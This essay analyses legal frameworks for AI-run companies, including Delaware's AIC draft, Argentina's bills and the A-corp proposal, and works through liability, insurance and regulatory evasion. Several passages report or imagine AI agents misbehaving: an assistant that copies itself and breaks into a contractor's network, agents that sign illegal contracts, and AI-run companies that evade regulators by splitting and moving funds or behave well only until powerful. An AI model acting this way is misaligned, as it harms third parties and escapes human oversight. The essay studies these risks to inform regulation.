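The insurer could close its AIC at any time. The café could try to close it too, because section 81-601 lets any creditor ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC. Grounds include inadequate capital, illegal activity and business outside the AIC's stated purpose. The Secretary of State and the attorney general can make the same request, and the court can order a milder remedy instead.

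State officials could act faster during the trial. The sandbox's administrator could suspend an AIC immediately and order it to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to believe its owner was breaking the rules or harming Delaware's residents. Applicants must swear that they have the technical ability to terminate the agent, though the draft doesn't require a drill. If the AIC loses its agent, the member has to run the business until it appoints a new one, which it must do within 30 days. An owner with no staff who understood flood claims would struggle to run the business in the meantime.

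Before dealing with the café, the AIC would have to make the disclosures in section 8008. They include:

- the owner's name and contact details
- the date when the test should end
- the fact that Delaware doesn't endorse the service
- how to complain to the state.

The company's name must also contain "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation of it, so an AIC couldn't conceal what it was, as Luna did with some job applicants. However, a café that buys a policy after receiving the disclosures accepts the Court of Chancery as the only place to sue, which would be inconvenient for a café in Oregon with a $6,000 claim.

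Each test can last 24 months, but the AIC's obligations may outlast it. If the AIC sold the café a one-year policy in the final month, the cover would continue for 11 months after the test. Section 8009 requires the sandbox participant, here the insurer, to keep meeting such obligations or find someone else who will. This is one of the best provisions in the draft because it makes a company that will still exist responsible for them.

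The Delaware bill's weakness is that the whole Act expires 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it. An AIC that registered a year after enactment could finish its test on the day the Act expired, with policies still running and two years of record-keeping ahead. The draft has no clause that preserves these duties. Delaware's general law might preserve some of them, but adding a sentence to the bill would remove the doubt.

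### Argentina's two bills

President Javier Milei's government sent its bill to Congress on 29 May 2026. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, describes companies that do business through AI agents or other autonomous systems without needing employees. These companies would have to have "Automated" in their names. The bill would also create a type of company modelled on a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which records its rules and decisions on a blockchain.

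Milei went further in a Financial Times article on 4 June, headlined "Argentina invites AI to free itself" (The Nerve, 2026). He described "non-human corporations" that need no human shareholders. He wrote that limited liability is "not a luxury for such entities; it is a precondition for their existence" (quoted in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams*).

The Argentine bill still requires people in several roles. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the DAO form needs a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter, who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Companies subject to money-laundering rules must have a human compliance officer. Legal commentators say directors still answer for any AI system they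 set up or oversee.

The promoter's unlimited liability may not help many customers. If it covers only obligations from setting up the company, a café whose claim the software refuses two years later would have to rely on the company's own money.

The bill also makes it harder to restrict what companies do. Marval reports that a company that doesn't specify its purpose could carry on any lawful activity. Its owners therefore couldn't become liable for exceeding a stated purpose, whereas owners in Delaware could. Registries and enforcement authorities couldn't issue resolutions that restrict what the law allows. The bill was still before Congress when The Next Web reported on it in July.

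A rival bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house of Congress, includes human responsibility in its title. The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* would give full legal personality and limited liability to an "automated company", whose ordinary operations don't require human employees. The bill would presume that using AI to run a company is lawful, but the company would remain liable for any harm it caused.

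Article 21 requires every automated company to have at least one compliance officer, who must be a human resident of Argentina. The officer answers for whether the software operates lawfully and for duties to workers, consumers and the tax authority. Article 23 requires records from which an authority or court can reconstruct important automated decisions. Article 22 requires liability insurance once a company passes a size or risk threshold, which later regulations would set.

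Under SIMOSO, if the officer's post stays empty for more than 30 days, limited liability stops applying to obligations that arose during the vacancy. The directors and any owners who accepted the vacancy owe those debts personally, even if the company later fills the post. Suppose an officer leaves on 1 March, her replacement starts on 20 April, and the company runs up $80,000 of debt in between. Its directors could owe the whole $80,000, apparently including debts from the first 30 days.

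This gives the company a strong reason to appoint an officer, but not to give that officer any power. Article 21 doesn't entitle the officer to stop the software, see its error rates or spend money on repairs. If the insurer were an automated company in Argentina, it could name a junior employee and give her none of these powers. She would then be close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If the company voluntarily registers its critical AI systems, she gets a presumption of diligence, which offers her some protection but no more control.

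It is also unclear whether the officer must pay consumers with her own money or only represent the company before courts and regulators. Few people would accept personal liability at a company that makes 200,000 decisions a day. The bill should specify the officer's role and give her the right to suspend the system.

### The proposals compared

| | Delaware's draft | Argentina's government bill | SIMOSO |
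|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The AIC, and its owner in some cases | The company, with a human representative and promoter in the DAO form; directors who supervise AI | The company and a resident human officer |
| With what money | Capital that the owner must maintain; insurance is optional | The company's assets, plus the promoter's for obligations at formation | The company's assets, plus insurance for larger risks |
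| On what evidence | A signed record of every action; presumed knowledge and intent | Blockchain records in the DAO form | Records that let officials audit important decisions |
| Who can stop it | The owner, the sandbox's officials, or a court at the request of a creditor or the state | No special power reported; registries couldn't add restrictions of their own | No special power in the articles on automated companies |
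| Status | Not introduced by 19 November 2026 | Before Congress in July 2026 | A proposal in the lower house |

Delaware's draft has the strongest financial rules and the strongest power to stop a company, at least during the trial. SIMOSO is better for consumers, whom Delaware's trial excludes, and it is the only one of the three known to require insurance for larger risks. A law would probably work better than any of the three if it combined Delaware's capital rules and power to suspend with SIMOSO's insurance and a human officer who can stop the software.

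### The case for a new kind of company

Supporters argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law prepares for them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez want to give each autonomous business a legal identity, so that its conduct can be traced and anyone it harms has a defendant to sue. They warn that the activity will otherwise move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Milei similarly replied to a critic that a legal category would make such companies easier to regulate, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*.

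This argument has some merit. A café that dealt with an AIC would know its owner's name, the end date of the test and where to complain, while one that dealt with a program on an anonymous network might know none of this. The signed records and presumed knowledge would also make some claims easier to prove than against an ordinary company that uses AI agents.

But Delaware's sandbox is voluntary, and operators who want to avoid courts won't apply if they have to disclose their legal history, capital and contact details. The sandbox would mostly attract businesses that are already easy to find, so it is weak protection against the anonymous operators its supporters describe.

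Supporters also understate what existing law can do. Spotlight Delaware reports that Patrick Callahan, who chaired the Delaware committee behind the draft, said no clear party is accountable when agents' transactions go wrong. As an example of agents already at work, he said Morgan Stanley gives them access to stock trading platforms. But if one of those agents placed a disastrous order, the bank's customers would know to sue the bank. The gap Callahan describes is real when a program has no solvent company behind it.

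### Norm Ai's part in the proposal

Norm Ai has a commercial interest in the debate. It sells AI systems that help businesses comply with regulations, so a new kind of company that must document every action could bring it customers. Its founder wrote the case for the AIC with the official whose office would run the trial. According to their article, a public-private partnership "led by Norm Ai" is developing the framework for businesses to take part. The Innovation Attorney reports that the statute was "drafted alongside Norm Ai", which investors valued at $1.2 billion in June.

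The company's exact influence on the text is uncertain. Spotlight Delaware names John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, as the principal drafter, and found it unclear whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the trial. The idea also had support before the draft appeared. Delaware News, the state's press service, quotes politicians who supported the resolution that began the work. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" to an April 2026 post in which the billionaire Mark Cuban said a state should let people form companies with AI agents.

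Delaware also has a financial interest, because company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so 100,000 of them would add $100 million a year. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of entity would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

These problems don't refute the arguments for the AIC, but they make the trial's supervision important. The Secretary of State would chair the supervising committee, appoint two of its ten voting members, set the minimum capital and run the sandbox or choose who does. If she suspended an AIC, its owner would appeal to the committee she chairs, and no court could review the committee's decision under the usual administrative procedures. The draft has no conflict-of-interest rule of its own. Lawmakers could add one that bars anyone who sells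 services to AICs from the committee, and could also require regular public reports of complaints and failures.

### Objections to the bills

James Comer, the Republican chair of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer on 26 October. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he asked for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. Comer worries that putting an AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harm, and he warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

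The text partly answers Comer. An owner who uses an AIC for fraud, gives it too little capital or runs it carelessly may be held liable. But if the owner is careful and the agent still causes more harm than the AIC can pay for, the victims may bear the rest of the loss.

According to TechSpot, Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker told the Financial Times that the shield seemed too generous and lacked a well-developed justification. Zeberkiewicz had earlier told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC protects its owners "like any limited liability company".

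That comparison leaves out an important difference. When an employee of an ordinary LLC carelessly injures someone, the victim can sue the employee as well as the company, but an AIC may have no such employee. Section 81-303(c) also stops courts from treating an adequately funded AIC as merely its owner's instrument, a common argument for making an owner pay.

Zeberkiewicz also described the shield as the reason a business would join the trial, which makes Baker's question harder to answer. A business can already run AI agents inside an ordinary LLC, whose owners have limited liability. The AIC's shield gives owners little reason to accept capital tests and state supervision unless it protects them better than an LLC does, and in that case the drafters should explain why owners deserve extra protection when software does the work. Exemptions from other rules might attract some applicants,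 but Callahan and another committee member told Spotlight Delaware they couldn't foresee which exemptions businesses would request.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari worries more about power than about unpaid claims. In a reply to Milei quoted by La Nación (2026), he accepted that AI agents with legal personality might create enormous wealth. But he compared legal personality to a key that would also open financial, economic and political systems to them, since agents could make every decision about hiring, investment, lawsuits and donations. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari answered that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and ruled the region as a private empire.

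Milei's reply that named entities are easier to regulate only partly answers this objection, because knowing which company made a donation doesn't limit how much it can give. Delaware's draft wouldn't limit donations either, since it lets an AIC have any lawful purpose except banking. The committee could impose conditions on each AIC during the trial, but a permanent law would need its own rules on political spending. Human managers can already follow an AI system's advice on whom to fund or sue, but they can also refuse it, whereas an AIC has no human manager who could.

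Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, according to The Next Web. Delaware's drafters could answer that the company is the legal person and the agent only manages it. The presumptions about what the agent knew and intended give the agent no rights and mostly help people who sue.

However, Suleyman's comparison also implies that a business is responsible for what it does with software, just as it is responsible for a false invoice it sends from a laptop. An AIC lets that business put the software in a separate company and, unless an exception applies, risk only the capital it must provide. How far the AIC departs from treating software as a tool would therefore depend on Delaware's rule on top-up payments, which is unresolved.

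## Can the threat of liability restrain a company run by software?

Liability can restrain a company run by software only if somebody who could prevent the harm stands to lose enough money. The A-corp, the most detailed academic design for such companies, would make that person easier to find but wouldn't ensure that they had enough to lose. If an AIC's owner risks only the capital required of it, the amount required largely determines how careful the company has reason to be.

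### What a manager has to lose

Liability deters a company run by people in three ways. Damages and fines cost its owners money. A manager who causes a disaster may lose a job, a bonus and the trust of future employers. For serious offences, a court can send the manager to prison.

When software manages a company, the loss of money is the only deterrent that clearly remains. An owner can replace a bad AI manager, but the program has no career to protect. Nobody can jail it either, as *Law at the Speed of AI* points out. A person who uses the company to commit a crime can still go to prison, but that threat deters nobody when no person planned the crime. Governments can also dissolve the companies they create, and *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) notes that this power covers companies run by AI. But dissolution is a weak threat if the owner can register a new company the same day.

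Losing the threat of prison matters because a company can treat a fine as a business expense. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) warns about "machine corporations" that software runs without people. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) summarises its argument that such a company can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. If an illegal shortcut earns $2 million and carries a 10% chance of a $10 million fine, the company gains $1 million on average. A human manager who also faced a 10% chance of prison might well refuse.

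A fine above $20 million would make the shortcut unprofitable only if the company could pay it. Developers also train models to refuse illegal requests, which may restrain an agent even when no penalty would. This training isn't reliable yet, since the AI agent Claudius was ready to sign an illegal onion contract.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if a court can order it to pay but it doesn't have the money. In 1986, the economist Steven Shavell analysed how this weakens a company's incentive to prevent accidents.

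Suppose an AI-run company controls the boilers in apartment buildings. Each year there is a 2% chance that its software overheats a boiler and starts a fire that does $50 million of damage to the neighbours. An independent safety switch would prevent the fire and costs $300,000 a year. The switch would save society an expected $1 million a year (2% of $50 million), so the company should buy it.

But the company has only $1 million. After a fire it would lose that, and the neighbours would bear the other $49 million. The switch therefore saves the company 2% of $1 million, or $20,000 a year, and skipping it is $280,000 cheaper. In general, preventing a harm H that has probability p is worth this much to a company with assets A:

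p × min(A, H)

The company would need $15 million at stake for the switch to pay for itself, because 2% of $15 million is $300,000. If Delaware set its minimum capital for AICs at $1 million, a company holding only that minimum would be $14 million short.

Even $15 million is too little if victims can't always prove their case. If they won only half the time, the company would need to have $30 million at stake. Good records make cases easier to prove, so they help prevent fires as well as compensate victims.

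A judgment-proof company may also keep running a business that it ought to close. Suppose there were no safety switch and the company earned $200,000 a year before paying damages. It would cause an average of $1 million of damage a year, but the business would still look profitable because the company would expect to pay only $20,000 a year in damages.

In the extreme case, the defendant owns nothing. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) imagines the law treating a self-driving car as a person. The manufacturer could then argue that the car itself should pay the damages, which would be "an empty formality".

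### Insurance and liable owners

The law could require the boiler company to insure against the full $50 million. The company wouldn't buy that much cover voluntarily, because a fair premium would be about $1 million a year for a risk that costs the company only $20,000. If the insurer priced the required cover by risk, the premium would be about $1 million without the switch and close to nothing with it, so the company would save roughly $1 million by spending $300,000 on the switch.

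This works only if the insurer can tell whether the switch is there. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the company gains nothing by buying the switch. Even the old incentive of $20,000 disappears, because the insurer would pay the neighbours for the fire.

The insurer would have to test the switch and confirm that the software can't disable it. It would also need to know which model controls the boilers, what its agents have permission to do, and when either changes, since an update could raise the risk from 2% to 10% overnight. Past accidents are a poor guide for new software. If 50 such companies each had a 2% risk of fire in a year, there would be a 36% chance of no fires at all, and the insurer might wrongly conclude that the companies were safe.

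Making the owner liable also changes the result. If an owner with $40 million must pay whatever the company can't, $41 million is at stake and the switch saves $820,000 a year. The owner can also inspect the company more easily than an insurer can. But the owner must have enough money to cover the damage. The Next Web reports that a bill from Argentina's government would give a human promoter unlimited liability for some obligations. A promoter with $50,000 couldn't pay for a $50 million fire.

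| Arrangement | Yearly saving from the $300,000 switch | Does the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company with $1 million, no insurance | $20,000 | No |
| Company with $15 million, no insurance | $300,000 | It breaks even |
| Required insurance, priced by risk | About $1 million | Yes |
| Required insurance, same price for everyone | Nothing | No |
| Company with $1 million and a liable owner with $40 million | $820,000 | Yes |

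When everybody knows the right precaution, a regulator can require it. Liability is more useful for dangers that the company or its supplier understands better than any regulator does.

Insurance is harder to provide when many companies run on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 boiler companies. If their fires are unrelated, it can expect about 20 a year, and $1 billion in premiums would roughly cover them. If instead a fault in the shared model has a 2% chance each year of starting fires at all 1,000 companies at once, the insurer would usually pay nothing but would owe $50 billion in a year when that happened.

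Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that shared faults make the model's developer the most important party to deter, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Developers now bear only a small fraction of the harm that defects in their models cause. Zucca would make them liable for that harm and require them to hold capital to pay for it. Zucca also warns that ordinary solvency rules may not reward prevention. If a rule requires enough capital to cover losses in 99.5% of years, a shared failure with a 0.4% yearly chance falls outside it, so preventing that failure wouldn't lower the capital requirement.

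### LoPucki's warning and the A-corp

In 2018 the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that the law should ban algorithms from running businesses, because such businesses would be useful mostly for crime. LoPucki also feared that they would move to whichever country regulated them least. Brensing writes in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) that newer rules on disclosing a company's real owners partly address these concerns. Those rules now do less in the United States, because the Treasury exempts companies formed there from reporting their owners.

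Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think that a special kind of company would help the law control AI agents, and that the law should eventually require agents that deal with the public to act through one. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a legal person like any other company, with human owners but AI managers.

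In one illustration of the problem, a person asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision or for whom.

An A-corp would tie each act to a person by requiring its human owners to register publicly. This would help the boiler company's neighbours find out whom to sue. But Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability by default, so the owner would normally lose only the $1 million in the company. They defend this by arguing that courts can already make owners pay when they underfund a company or cause harm through their own carelessness, and that liability deters nothing when the owner couldn't have prevented the harm.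 But the boiler owner could have bought a switch, and the neighbours would have to prove that failing to buy it was careless. Arbel and colleagues would accept more liability for owners if it proved necessary in practice.

Registration also works only if the software has an owner who can be identified. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* describes an automated newsletter that keeps publishing and collecting payments after the record of its owner is lost. The economist Tyler Cowen raises a related case, in which agents create new agents that nobody asked for. The paper suggests giving ownership of such software to whoever first takes control of it, and paying them a bounty if it isn't worth owning. That would give somebody a reason to control it in future, but the new owner couldn't have prevented the harm it had already done.

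In an A-corp, one AI manager holds a master key and uses digital certificates to give other agents limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier checks each permission against a public registry, and a transaction outside the limit fails. Investigators can later trace every signed act. The A-corp couldn't escape responsibility by arguing that an agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would recognise only the company.

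Requiring a signature should work well for payments and contracts, where somebody can check it. It does much less to restrain an agent that breaks into a computer or overheats a boiler, since neither act needs a signature. According to Arbel and colleagues, an A-corp that acts without its certificate has, "as far as law is concerned, done nothing". If courts applied that to accidents, an agent could protect its company by not signing. The law should instead hold an A-corp responsible for any agent that it pays to run, whether or not the agent signs.

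### Would an A-corp respond to penalties?

Arbel and colleagues argue that identifying the owner isn't enough, because owners can't watch everything their agents do. They want penalties to influence the agents directly, which requires telling one AI actor from another. They compare the problem to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If the law always punishes Anna and Betty doesn't care about her, Betty has no reason to behave. If the twins share goals, punishing only one may not deter either. Copies of an AI system could resemble either pair, and nobody can reliably tell which by looking inside the model.

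One proposal is to have the A-corp hold the money and computing power its AI agents use, so that liability doesn't depend on counting the agents. An agent needs these resources to pursue any goal, so a fine makes its goal harder to reach and gives the agents in charge a reason to obey the law. They also have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. The company should then behave like a single actor, however many programs it contains.

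The argument requires agents to manage money competently, but it doesn't require software to fear anything. The shop trials are discouraging because Claudius was told to make a profit and still sold metal cubes below cost. Better models will probably do better, but an agent that must finish a task by a deadline may not consider what the company can afford afterwards.

Even a perfectly competent A-corp with $1 million would skip the safety switch because, like any other manager, it would calculate that $20,000 is less than $300,000. Valuable future business could change that decision, because a company that expected to earn another $20 million would also risk losing that. But an owner might move the customers to a new company or withdraw the profits before a fire. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner whose AI managers have goals of their own might take out all the company's assets.

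The paper also considers an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. It answers that courts could seize an A-corp's visible assets, and that other A-corps would help to defend a legal order they profit from. Visible assets do make an A-corp easier to penalize than an agent with hidden money. Help from other A-corps is more speculative, since many of them might run on the same model and have the same fault. The paper also lists sudden catastrophic harm among the objections it will discuss but never answers it separately, although a fine can't deter an agent that expects to achieve its goal before a court can act.

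### Would competition favour careful companies?

If agents choose their partners badly, Arbel and colleagues expect competition to correct the mistake. An A-corp whose agents work towards different goals will waste its money, run out of computing power and close, leaving those whose agents share goals.

Competition may well produce companies with coherent goals, but those companies won't necessarily be careful. Suppose 100 boiler companies buy the switch and another 100 don't. Each has $1 million in assets, and its owner withdraws the profits. The companies without the switch make $500,000 a year, while those with it make $200,000 after paying for safety. After ten years, about 82 of the companies without switches are still in business, and each of their owners has made $3 million more than a careful competitor. The other 18 have caused fires that did $900 million of damage, but they could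 pay only $18 million of that.

Competition would favour careful companies only if careless ones paid more for fires. Mandatory insurance could make them pay more, as long as insurers set premiums according to risk. Without mandatory insurance, a well-organised A-corp might be better only at finding risks that other people will pay for.

The process also works only if failing companies close. Andon Labs kept Luna's shop open at a loss because it could learn from the shop and gain publicity. A large business could similarly keep a badly run A-corp operating for years.

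### AI companies inside a human holding company

Brensing proposes a different structure, in which AI systems run operating companies that each have a limited purpose. A holding company controlled by people owns these companies and carries the ultimate liability. People could reverse the arrangement if it went badly. Brensing is preparing a trial with limited companies in the European Union.

The design suits the boiler company well if the holding company guarantees its debts. With $20 million in the holding company, the switch would save $420,000 a year, so the people in control would have a reason to buy it. The guarantee has to be explicit because a holding company, like any other shareholder, normally has limited liability for its subsidiaries' debts. If the holding company had only $500,000, having people in control wouldn't make anyone buy the switch.

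Brensing objects that current law will increasingly hold people responsible for decisions they don't make. The people in the holding company could end up in that position. But liability can still restrain the company when the people who bear it make no daily decisions, as long as they can require precautions and shut the business down.

Brensing describes a similar proposal in which one master LLC would administer an AI model and each use of the model would have its own legally separate fund. This would stop a failure in one business from draining the others. But victims would have less money to collect from, so each fund would need enough capital or insurance of its own.

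### Copying the company and moving the money

Software can copy itself, and companies are cheap to register. Suppose a boiler company has $15 million, and its owner divides it into 15 companies that each have $1 million and control a fifteenth of the boilers. The overall chance of a fire is the same, but a fire now costs the owner $1 million instead of $15 million. The value of the switches to the owner falls from $300,000 a year to $20,000.

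Arbel and colleagues doubt that A-corps would multiply in this way, because each new one costs money to register and fund, and dividing a business makes it harder to run. But at the $1,000 a year that Delaware plans to charge an AIC, 15 companies would pay $15,000 a year, and the owner would still be $265,000 a year better off than with one company that bought the switches. The added difficulty might deter a human manager more than it would deter software that can handle 15 sets of accounts as easily as one.

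According to Legal Theory Blog, Zucca expects businesses to get around any capital rule that applies to each company separately, because splitting into several companies is cheap. He would add together the liability of all companies under common control, which would put the full $15 million at stake again and remove the reason to split.

Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, as Markovic describes it, is harder to stop. Thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files many court challenges at once, moves the money to sister companies and creates new ones to hold it. At least four US states ban AI personhood, but such bans wouldn't help, because each business would be an ordinary company run by software.

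People already hide money in chains of companies, and courts can often reverse a transfer that a debtor made to cheat its creditors. Automation mainly changes the speed and cost. If software moved $1 million through 20 companies in an hour, the neighbours might need lawyers in several countries to trace it. Banks could help by freezing transfers between related companies once a serious claim arrived. Arbel and colleagues similarly propose using access to American markets and computing power to make foreign companies comply.

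Hoel and Aguirre want AI systems to be registered, to be controlled by people, and to make decisions that a court can read. Markovic reports that they would require every company to have at least one identifiable person with real control over it. They also want international anti-money-laundering standards to deny bank access to companies that don't comply. Requiring real control is better than requiring a name on a form, but they admit they don't know how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human. They also haven't settled how far one country could restrict companies formed in another.

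### The gradual loss of human influence

Even perfect liability rules cover only harms that someone can sue over. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and cooperation. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want.

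An insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI agents breaks no contract with its customers. If 10,000 other companies do the same, workers lose much of their bargaining power. Liability can't prevent this, because each step may be lawful and no court could say which company owes the workers damages.

Arbel and colleagues reply that AI will take over much of the economy whether or not A-corps exist, and that without A-corps the profits may go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only after it has a record of trustworthy conduct.

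This reply depends on voters keeping the power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel, 2026) raises a worry similar to Harari's, that an AI system running a company would in effect inherit the company's right to spend money on elections. A government that relied on A-corps for much of its revenue might also hesitate to restrict them. Delaware, which already relies heavily on company taxes and fees, could face this problem with AICs. Limits on political spending and on the size of AI-run companies would be easier to pass before such companies had much money to spend on opposing them.
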